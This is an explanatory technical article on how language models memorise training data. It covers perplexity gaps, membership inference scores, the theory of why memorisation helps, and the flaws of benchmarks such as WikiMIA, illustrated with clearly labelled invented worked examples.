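# Training-data memorisation and the perplexity gap in language models

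## What are perplexity, training members and memorisation?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to a very large body of example text, the training data. As a side effect, the model tends to predict its training text slightly better than similar text it was not trained on. Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so this difference is called the perplexity gap. The gap is small for most texts, but for a few it is so large that the model can reproduce a passage word for word.

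Memorisation matters for privacy because organisations now train models on material such as patient records. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model can reveal a patient's diagnosis to anyone who finds the right prompt. Memorisation also matters for copyright. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that OpenAI's models had allegedly memorised, a case that *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses. Courts have since disagreed on when training amounts to unlawful copying, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). Researchers also worry about benchmark contamination. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall of the answers rather than ability.

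### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that a program called a tokenizer converts into integers. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. To score an existing text, it looks up the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it.

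Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. That product is awkward for comparisons, since every factor is below 1 and so a long text always comes out less probable than its own first half. The usual remedy is to take the logarithm of each probability, change the sign and average over the n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Take a text of four tokens, scored by the same model before and after some training on that text. The probabilities are invented.

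| Token | Probability before | −ln p | Probability after | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.15 | | 0.89 |

Before training, the four probabilities multiply to 0.01. The loss is 1.15 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms) and the perplexity is 3.16. This means that the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. After training, the product is 0.0288, the loss is 0.89 and the perplexity is 2.43. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the third token, which the model had predicted worst.

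Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and report the loss in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 1.15 nats are 1.66 bits, and the perplexity is the same either way. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. Here the loss fell by 0.26 nats, so the perplexity fell by a factor of e^0.26, or 1.30, from 3.16 to 2.43. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it is hard to compare two models that use very different tokenizers.

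### Members, non-members and the perplexity gap

A text is a member if it was in a model's training data and a non-member if it was not. A text can become a member during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict tokens across a very large, general collection of text, or during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on a more specialised collection.

The boundary between members and non-members is not sharp, because the web is full of near-copies. Deleting a news story from the training data does not really make it a non-member if a reprint with one word changed remains. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, therefore count a text as a non-member only if the training data contained neither the text nor anything sufficiently close to it.

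The perplexity gap is how much lower a model's perplexity, or its loss, is on members than on comparable non-members. The four-token example above exaggerates it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents at random into the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A single copy of a document lowered the model's loss on it by an average of about a twelfth of the 0.26 nats in that example.

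A model can memorise individual passages even when its average loss is only slightly lower on training data than on unseen text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, went through its training data about twelve times, and its loss on that data was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. Many people took this small gap to mean that such models did not memorise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, then generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised, and found that more than 600 were verbatim training text.

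A low perplexity cannot by itself show that a particular text was a training member. Any competent model predicts a well-known nursery rhyme or a standard software licence almost perfectly because so many copies exist, and one more copy in the training data would hardly change that. Other texts are easy to predict even without copies in the training data. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having seen that exact sequence. A high perplexity doesn't rule out membership either, since an odd, badly formatted page may have a high perplexity even though it was in the training data.

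The naive rule failed badly in an experiment with images. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and guessed that the images with the lowest loss were members. The guess should be most reliable for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, but it was right for only 48% of them, slightly worse than chance.

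To account for how predictable a text is anyway, researchers use a reference model, a second model whose training data did not include the text. The reference ratio is the first model's average log-probability per token minus the reference model's. (It is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities.) If the model before training serves as the reference in the four-token example, the reference ratio is −0.89 − (−1.15), or 0.26. For the nursery rhyme, both models give high probabilities, so the ratio is near zero. How well this works depends on how closely the reference model resembles the model under test, and with a poor choice, easy texts are again confused with training texts.

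### Three things called memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorisation" for at least three properties. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) lists all three as established ways to study memorisation, but researchers use them to answer different questions.

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of it, compared with the same model trained without that text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues introduced the measure for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), averaging the difference over many models trained on different subsets of the data. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the idea with an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from grammar and sense, so less of their recital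 depends on having studied the paragraph. Zhang and colleagues scored each text by the gain in the share of tokens predicted correctly. Formulaic news items about newly listed stock options, which differ in little beyond the company and the figures, scored about 0.04, while an unusual report printed all in capitals scored 0.65.

Extractable memorisation concerns what a model outputs. An everyday equivalent is an actor who hears the cue and recites the rest of the speech. The generation probability is the probability that the model outputs one particular continuation of a given prompt. Extraction requires this probability to be high enough for the text to appear within a realistic number of attempts, which is a demanding condition. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the probability of generating all fifty is about 1 in 200. At the loss of 0.89 nats per token from the example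 above, a perplexity of only 2.43, it falls to about 1 in 10^19.

A model leaks membership when an outsider can tell from its behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Trying to work this out is called membership inference. A model can leak membership without being able to reproduce the text, just as someone who claims never to have watched a film can give themselves away by smiling just before each joke, even if they can't quote a line.

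The three can give different results. A model may recite the software licence perfectly while the counterfactual memorisation of any one document containing it is close to zero, since deleting that document leaves thousands of others. Deleting every copy would give a different result, so it is important to say what the comparison removes. Ghosh and colleagues found a related conflict within a single set of training runs. They trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. By a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual measure reversed the order, because the frequent string had more structure in common with the rest of the data and the model could predict it well even without training on it.

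An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in a model's training data even when extracting the text is impractical. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used a test with 128 reference models to rank texts by how likely they were to be training members. Of the 1,000 texts ranked most likely, 713 were members. Even for the most extractable of those 713, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to output the text.

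*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that extraction implies memorisation, which implies membership. The argument holds only if the output really is extraction. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a model had completed word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were simple patterns that a model can continue without having seen them. Verbatim completions should therefore be checked against comparable non-members before they are treated as evidence of membership.

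Finally, counterfactual memorisation does not always leak in a usable way. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues could measure the average effect of one copy across thousands of documents, but they could rarely use it to identify an individual document, because documents vary so much for other reasons.

### AUC and the detection rate

A membership test gives each text a score, such as the reference ratio, and declares the text a member if the score is above some threshold. Suppose that a test has scored four members and 100 non-members, with these invented results:

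| Score | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 23 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. The member with a score of 9 ranks above 99 non-members, the members with 6 and 5 rank above 75 each, and the member with 3 ranks above 50. The member therefore ranks higher in 299 of the 400 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

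The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of members that the test catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members. With 100 non-members, that allows one mistake. The threshold has to be 8.5, so that only the non-member at 9.5 lies above it, and the test catches one of the four members, or 25%. If the non-member at 8.5 moved up to 9.2, the AUC would fall only slightly, from 0.7475 to 0.745, but the threshold would have to rise to 9.2 and the detection rate would drop to zero.

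Which metric to trust depends on how much harm a false accusation would do. *ReCaLL* (2024), a paper on one such test, reports the detection rate as well as the AUC because falsely calling a text a member can do much more harm than missing one. Carlini and colleagues argue from the attacker's side, comparing two hypothetical attacks that have the same average accuracy, though only the first exposes anyone. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about everybody.

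A test can look good by AUC and still detect few members at a low false-positive rate. Banaei and colleagues tested documents inserted once into the training data, using the best possible reference model, an otherwise matching model trained without those documents. They obtained an AUC of 0.767 but a detection rate of 3.8% at 1% false positives. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that test would flag 38 texts correctly and 10 wrongly. If only one text in a hundred were a member, wrong flags would outnumber correct ones by about 26 to 1.

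## Why does training on a text lower its perplexity?

Training on a text adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that text fastest. This adjustment also lowers the loss on similar texts, but usually by less. These differences add up to the perplexity gap.

### One gradient step

The gradient of a text's loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. In the simplest form of training, called gradient descent, the software multiplies the gradient g(x) of a text x by a small number η, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters. If the step is small enough, then:

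fall in loss on x ≈ η × |g(x)|²

fall in loss on another text y ≈ η × g(x)·g(y)

Here |g(x)|² is the squared length of the gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries. The dot product g(x)·g(y) multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g(x) = (3, 1), g(y) = (2, −1) and η = 0.01. The squared length of g(x) is 9 + 1 = 10, so a step on x lowers the loss on x by 0.10. The dot product of g(x) and g(y) is 6 − 1 = 5, so the same step lowers the loss on y by 0.05. If x is a member and y isn't, the step adds 0.05 nats to the gap between them. Decreasing the first parameter reduces the loss on both texts, while decreasing the second reduces the loss on x but raises it on y. If the dot product were negative, the step on x would raise the loss on y.

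A step doesn't always favour the text it was taken on. A step on y would lower the loss on both texts by 0.05 and open no gap. Averaged over the two possible steps, however, the loss falls by 0.025 more on the trained text than on the other. This difference is η/2 times the squared length of g(x) − g(y), which is never negative. So if you pick one of two texts at random and train on it, you should expect a gap in its favour, and the gap is larger the more the two gradients differ.

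These formulas become inaccurate for large steps, because the gradient changes as the parameters move. The correction grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. For example, with a curvature of 100 along g(x), the loss on x would really fall by 0.05 instead of 0.10, and doubling the step size would reduce the fall to zero. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, derives a similar error term for models trained to minimise squared error.

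The formulas also change with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's movement by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example, this would lower the loss on x by 0.04 and on y by 0.01, a ratio of four to one instead of two to one. Developers also usually average the gradients of a whole batch of texts before each step. In a batch of 1,000, x's own gradient would lower the loss on x by 0.0001 instead of 0.10, and the rest of the fall would come from what x has in common with the other 999 texts.

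### What later steps do

The step on x moved the two parameters by −0.03 and −0.01. If the next step is on y and the gradients haven't changed, it moves them by −0.02 and +0.01. The second parameter is then back where it started, while the first has moved by −0.05 in total, which lowers the perplexity of both texts and of any other text with the same pattern.

This is not yet forgetting in the counterfactual sense, because a model that skipped x and took only the step on y would still differ from the first model by exactly the step on x. The difference fades only if the gradients change as the parameters move. Suppose the later texts are easiest to predict when the second parameter has one particular value. Training then moves both models towards that value. If each step closes 10% of the remaining distance, only 12% of the original difference is left after 20 steps. The difference lasts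 longer in directions that hardly affect how well the model predicts the later texts.

The first parameter also ends up at nearly the same value in both models, because both learn the same pattern from other texts. The general skill stays, but a model trained without x has it too, so the skill no longer counts as memorisation of x. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) similarly divides the effect of replacing one example into the effect of the example's initial gradient and a drift that arises because the rest of training then has a different effect. The OLMo 2 experiment, described later, measured both the benefit to similar texts and the decay.

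Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested what happens when the shared pattern is harder to learn. They fine-tuned models on synthetic job-applicant files, each with a "portal number" calculated from six details in the file by a rule that the text never stated. They varied the difficulty of the rule and kept the files otherwise identical. To measure memorisation, they checked whether the model could predict the number from the applicant's name and ID without the file. When the rule was easy, the model learned to calculate the numbers within a few passes through the data and memorised almost none of them. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower its loss only by linking each number to its applicant, and it memorised more.

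### The average gap is average counterfactual memorisation

The gradient formulas are approximations, but there is also an exact result that doesn't depend on how the model learns. Draw n training texts z₁ to zₙ independently from one source, train a model on them and measure its loss on one of them, zᵢ. Then swap zᵢ for a fresh text from the same source, train again and measure the loss on zᵢ, which is now a non-member. The replace-one identity is:

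expected test loss − expected training loss = average over i of the expected rise in the loss on zᵢ when it is swapped out

The proof compares the loss on zᵢ before and after the swap. Before the swap, the average loss over all i is the training loss. After the swap, the training set still consists of n independent texts from the source, and zᵢ is another independent text that is not among them, so the loss on zᵢ is a test loss. Subtracting one from the other gives the identity.

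Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved a mirror-image version that considers what happens to the fresh text when it is added to the training set. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) proves both versions.

We can check the identity by hand on a tiny model. Each text is a single token, A or B with equal probability, and the training set contains two texts. The model counts the As and Bs in the training set, adds one to each count, and divides by the new total to get probabilities.

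| Training set | Probability of A | Loss on an A |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3/4 | 0.288 |
| A and B, in either order | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| B and B | 1/4 | 1.386 |

If a particular A is in the training set, the other token is equally likely to be A or B, so the expected loss on that A is 0.490. If a random token replaces it in the training set, the three rows of the table have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the expected loss is 0.765. The difference is 0.275 nats. By symmetry it is the same for B, so this is also the gap between test and training loss. Even a model that only counts tokens has a perplexity gap, because including a token in the training set slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it.

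Bousquet and Elisseeff assumed that training involves no randomness and that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Neither is true of language models, but the identity still holds if you average over all positions in the training order and over the random choices in training. It also requires members and non-members to come from the same source. If the test texts are newer than the training texts, for instance, the measured gap also includes any difference in how hard the two sets are to predict.

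Counterfactual memorisation usually involves deleting a text instead of swapping it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved the corresponding result for classification errors. With deletion, the only difference is that the test error comes from models trained on n − 1 examples, which hardly matters when n is large. The average gap is therefore practically equal to average counterfactual memorisation.

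We can therefore calculate average memorisation from two ordinary accuracy figures. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on news articles predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training articles and 31.1% in held-out ones. If the two sets are comparable, average counterfactual memorisation is the difference, about 0.165 on their accuracy scale. That is between the 0.04 for the formulaic stock-option items and the 0.65 for the report in capitals. The models were small and were trained for 60 passes over their data, so the figure would be far too high for a typical pretrained model.

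We can infer little about any single text from the identity. If training lowers the loss by 3 nats per token on one text in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average gap is only 0.003 nats. This is how GPT-2 could have a small gap and still recite hundreds of passages. The identity is also an average over all possible training sets, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it gives no guarantee for the one actually used.

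### Can accurate prediction require memorisation?

A model that learned only general patterns, and nothing about individual texts, would have no perplexity gap. Feldman argues that for some kinds of data such a model would be less accurate even on new examples.

His argument is about classifiers, which assign a label to each example, such as "bird" to a photograph. He treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one species from one angle. In one of his examples, here with 1,000 training examples, half of the data comes from 500 groups that each make up a thousandth of it, and the other half from 500,000 groups that each make up a millionth.

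On average, about 184 of the training examples will each be the only representative of one of the more common groups. Memorising each of their labels is useful because one new example in a thousand will come from the same group. About 500 more will each be the only representative of one of the very rare groups, and memorising their labels is practically useless. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds, so its most accurate strategy is to memorise all 684 labels. If it instead guessed between two equally likely labels, it would get about another 9% of all new examples wrong.

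Feldman's general result is:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. In the example above it is about 0.27/1,000. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the nth most common group is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000 and roughly 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common labels, a learner that didn't fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

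The argument needs several assumptions:

- Groups with a frequency of around 1/n must make up a substantial share of the data. If all the rare groups were much rarer than that, memorising them would gain almost nothing.
- The learner must not know the frequencies in advance, or be able to work out the labels of one-off examples from the rest of the data.
- Learning one example must improve predictions for the rest of its group.
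- The label given in the data must be more likely to be right than any other.

Some of this plausibly applies to language. The name of a small town's mayor may appear in only one training document, and a model that hasn't memorised the name will get it wrong elsewhere. But answering a question about the mayor requires only the name, not the document's wording, and Feldman's theorem is about labels. He notes that later work found some distributions where near-optimal accuracy requires memorising information about entire examples. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

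The best direct evidence that Feldman cites comes from image classifiers. When he and Zhang removed memorised examples from the training data, accuracy on new images fell significantly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found the most counterfactual memorisation in unconventional text, such as tables, passages in capitals and multilingual pages, followed by news reports of specific events, which fits the theory. But the models memorised little of the hardest texts, because they couldn't learn them well even when trained on them. Accuracy on held-out text also began to fall after about 5 of the 60 training passes, so much of the later memorisation did not help the models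 predict new text.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a lot of memorisation is unnecessary, at least in fine-tuning. They trained a reference model on one half of the data and a second model on the other half, penalising the second model wherever it predicted a token much better than the reference model did. This reduced memorisation of personal details to nearly the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness. By contrast, differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

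I don't think this refutes Feldman, since a stranger's phone number is a one-off detail that doesn't help predict any other text. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the same distinction, saying that models probably memorise all rare examples, including mislabelled ones, but that memorising only some of them improves predictions on new data. A model could also be useful on average while doing worse on rare cases, which is where Feldman expects the harm. Still, a single copy of a text lowered its loss only slightly in the OLMo 2 experiment, so a model can do well without closely fitting most of the texts it sees once.

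### Which tokens carry the gap?

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) point out in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is", the strength is only 0.05, compared with 0.99 for an unfamiliar surname with a probability of 0.01.

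This suggests that names, numbers and unusual wording should account for most of the gap. However, a large training update from one text creates a gap only if other texts don't produce similar updates. A medical term may be hard for a general model to predict, but if it appears in every clinical note, fine-tuning will improve predictions of it in both members and non-members.

Ilić and colleagues tested their prediction by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they found:

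| Fine-tuned model's top guess | Moved up in members | Moved up in non-members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 69.1% | 51.8% | 17.3 points |
| Right | 32.1% | 27.8% | 4.3 points |

The difference was also several times larger for wrong guesses in a news model and a code model. Some of this is built into the measure, because a token the original model already ranked first can't move up. But *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) found a similar pattern using probabilities. In the example texts it analysed, about 91% of the hard-to-predict tokens became more probable in members, compared with 70% in non-members. The 70% shows how much of the improvement on hard tokens is general learning.

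For the same reason, the tokens whose loss falls most are not always the best evidence of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. In these models, the tokens with the largest falls in loss often improved almost as much in non-members. Smaller, consistent changes in tokens specific to one text were better evidence of membership.

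The results for names and numbers are less tidy. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, gave each token in a set of news articles a membership score, based mainly on how much more probable it was under a fine-tuned model than under reference models. They then grouped the tokens by type:

| Type of token | Average score | Share among the top 1% of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 0.156 | 2.2% |
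| Organisations | 0.114 | 1.6% |
| Sums of money | 0.103 | 0.4% |
| Words in none of the named categories | 0.095 | 0.9% |
| Cardinal numbers | 0.073 | 0.6% |
| Dates | 0.049 | 0.3% |

Names score highest, as expected, but dates and most numbers score below ordinary words. This may be because their training updates conflict. One article pushes the model towards "Tuesday" and the next towards "Thursday" in almost the same context, so later steps undo much of what earlier ones did. A surname is more likely to appear in a distinct context, which would reduce this conflict. In a second dataset, of documents containing synthetic personal information, private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the rest (0.076 against 0.090).

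Ordinary words also matter because there are so many of them. If we multiply each type's average score by its number of tokens, names of people account for only about 7% of the total in the news articles, while words outside the named categories account for about 70%. The scores don't directly measure the difference between members and non-members, so some of the total reflects general learning about news. All these per-token results come from fine-tuned models, and Ilić and colleagues expect the signal in pretrained models to be much weaker and more spread out.

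## How can the gap be measured without mistaking easy text for seen text?

Comparing a model's loss on its training data with its loss on held-out data often gives a misleading measure of the perplexity gap. Developers usually log training loss on text before the model has learned from it, and held-out texts tend to differ from training texts in ways besides being unseen.

### The trap in the training log

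Developers usually train large language models in a single pass through most of the data, so the logged training loss is itself a held-out loss. At each step, the software computes and logs the loss on a new batch before updating the parameters. If the four-token text from the first section came up in such a run, the log would show its loss before the update, 1.15, rather than the 0.89 afterwards.

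Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, noted that in single-epoch training the training loss, averaged over a few recent batches, approximately equals the test loss, so developers hardly need a separate validation set. But matching training and validation curves are then no evidence against memorisation. Each logged loss comes from a batch the model hasn't yet trained on, so the curves would match even if the model could recite every earlier batch. The logged loss includes the benefit of having trained on the same text before only from the second pass onward.

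To find the gap in single-pass training, you have to keep the old batches and score them again with a later version of the model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, did this with the final model from each of about 600 training runs. The final models performed about as well on the earliest batches as on unseen validation text, and better on some of the later ones.

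The best-retained batches were not always the last ones. In one run, the researchers cut the learning rate, or step size, to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The logged loss kept falling after the cut, but the re-scored loss was lowest for batches from before it, probably because the later updates were too small to fit their batches closely. The measured gap therefore depends on which training batches you re-score.

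### Scores that correct for easy text

Even when computed correctly, the loss on a single text is weak evidence of whether the model saw it in training, because texts differ so much in difficulty. Researchers have proposed several scores to correct for this. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares most of the common ones, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) reviews a wider set.

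In the table, L(x) is the loss of the model under test on text x, and pₜ is the probability it gives to the token at position t. The signs are chosen so that a higher score always points towards membership.

| Score | Formula | Correction for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −L(x) | None |
| Zlib | −L(x) / zlib(x) | Size of the text in bytes after compression |
| Min-K% | Average of ln pₜ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pₜ | Leaves out the easy tokens |
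| Min-K%++ | Average of (ln pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ over the k% of tokens where this is lowest | The model's own uncertainty at each position |
| Neighbourhood | Average loss on altered copies of x, minus L(x) | Loss on similar texts |
| Reference ratio | L_ref(x) − L(x) | Loss of a second model |

Zlib is an ordinary compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. Because L(x) is an average per token and the compressed size grows with length, longer texts get scores closer to zero, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

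Min-K% relies on the idea that an unseen text is more likely than a seen one to contain a few very surprising tokens. Min-K%++ also adjusts for the model's full distribution at each position. It subtracts μₜ from the token's log-probability and divides the result by σₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from that distribution. A token scores above zero if its log-probability is higher than this mean.

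This example uses invented numbers to show how these scores can disagree. It compares the four-token text from the first section, treated as a member, with an easier non-member.

| Token | Probability in member | Probability in non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Reference model's loss | 1.15 | 0.31 |

Calculating Min-K%++ also requires the probabilities of the other possible tokens at each position. Suppose the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over ten other tokens at every position except the non-member's third. There, one wrong token gets all of the remaining 0.6. With k = 25, both Min-K scores use only one of the four tokens.

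| Score | Member | Non-member | Member ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.89 | −0.34 | No |
| Min-K% | −1.61 | −0.92 | No |
| Min-K%++ | 0.50 | −1.22 | Yes |
| Reference ratio | 0.26 | −0.03 | Yes |

Loss and Min-K% both rank the easier text, the non-member, above the member. Min-K%++ ranks them correctly, but only because of the assumed distributions. If one wrong token had held the remaining 0.8 of the probability at the member's third position, the member would have scored −2 and ranked below the non-member.

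The reference ratio works here because the reference model's loss on the non-member is also low. It would fail with a reference model that was worse at predicting text on the non-member's subject. If that model's loss on the non-member were 0.70 instead of 0.31, the non-member's ratio would be 0.36, higher than the member's.

A good reference model should have learned from the same kind of data as the model under test, but not from the same texts. Such a model is hard to find because every developer collects most of the web. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references and found that most worked poorly, as did combining them all.

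The neighbourhood score needs no second model, but the altered copies have to be as natural as the original. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a member text with a random one, the loss test no longer flagged the text as a member, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of real non-members. A random token would also raise the loss on unseen text, so such a rise is not evidence of membership. Wu and Cao also note that it is hard to keep the alterations consistent from one text to the next.

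Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that most of these scores make the same comparison with different references. Using the plain loss amounts to choosing a reference that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so everything the model has learned about language counts as evidence of membership. Using a general language model as the reference removes the effect of ordinary grammar and common knowledge. Using a model trained on other records from the same collection also removes the effect of what those records have in common, leaving mostly what the tested model learned from its own records.

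### How comparisons fail

A score that can't detect whether a text was in the training data can still test very well if the members are easier to predict than the non-members for some other reason. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. This guarantees correct labels for any model trained between those dates, but the two sets also differ in their dates, names and topics.

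Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well one could separate the two sets without using a language model at all. They trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. At 5% false positives, they compared:

| Method | Uses the language model? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best published test (Min-K%++) | Yes | 43.2% |
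| Check whether the latest date in the text is before 2023 | No | 52.3% |
| Word-count classifier | No | 94.7% |

A high score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that a model has memorised anything. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) confirmed this using Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The paper compared Wikipedia articles from Pythia's validation set with articles written after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither set, but Min-K% still separated them.

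Removing the dates doesn't solve the problem. *SoK*, a 2024 review of membership tests by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (not the 2023 review with the same short title), examined a benchmark of Project Gutenberg books that matched members and non-members by original year of publication. A word-count classifier still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its ebooks. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of each book, the classifier's AUC was still 0.889. The books Gutenberg released later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

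Texts dated only a month apart can differ measurably. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a computer vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference deadline was 8 March.

Before any membership test, it is therefore good practice to check whether a classifier with no access to the model, often called a blind baseline, can tell the seen texts from the unseen ones. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ. Otherwise, there may still be a subtler difference that a stronger classifier would find. Beating the baseline is not enough to show that a membership test detects membership, since the test may just be better at recognising the difference between the sets.

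### Duplicates and deduplication

A random split into training and validation data avoids these differences, but the two sets still share text. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in validation texts also appeared in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. The average was 41% for biomedical papers and 77% for code from GitHub, so some texts counted as non-members are in effect members.

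Deleting non-members that overlap with the training data creates a new problem, because the ones that remain are unusual. Duan and colleagues showed this by keeping only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. The plain loss then appeared to detect members much better, as measured by AUC, but in a separate test by Meeus and colleagues, a classifier with no access to the model improved too.

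| Source of text | Loss, mild filter | Loss, strict filter | Blind baseline, mild filter | Blind baseline, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

For GitHub, even the mild filter distorted the comparison, and the loss did no better than the blind baseline. Duan and colleagues warned against using the strict filter to build benchmarks.

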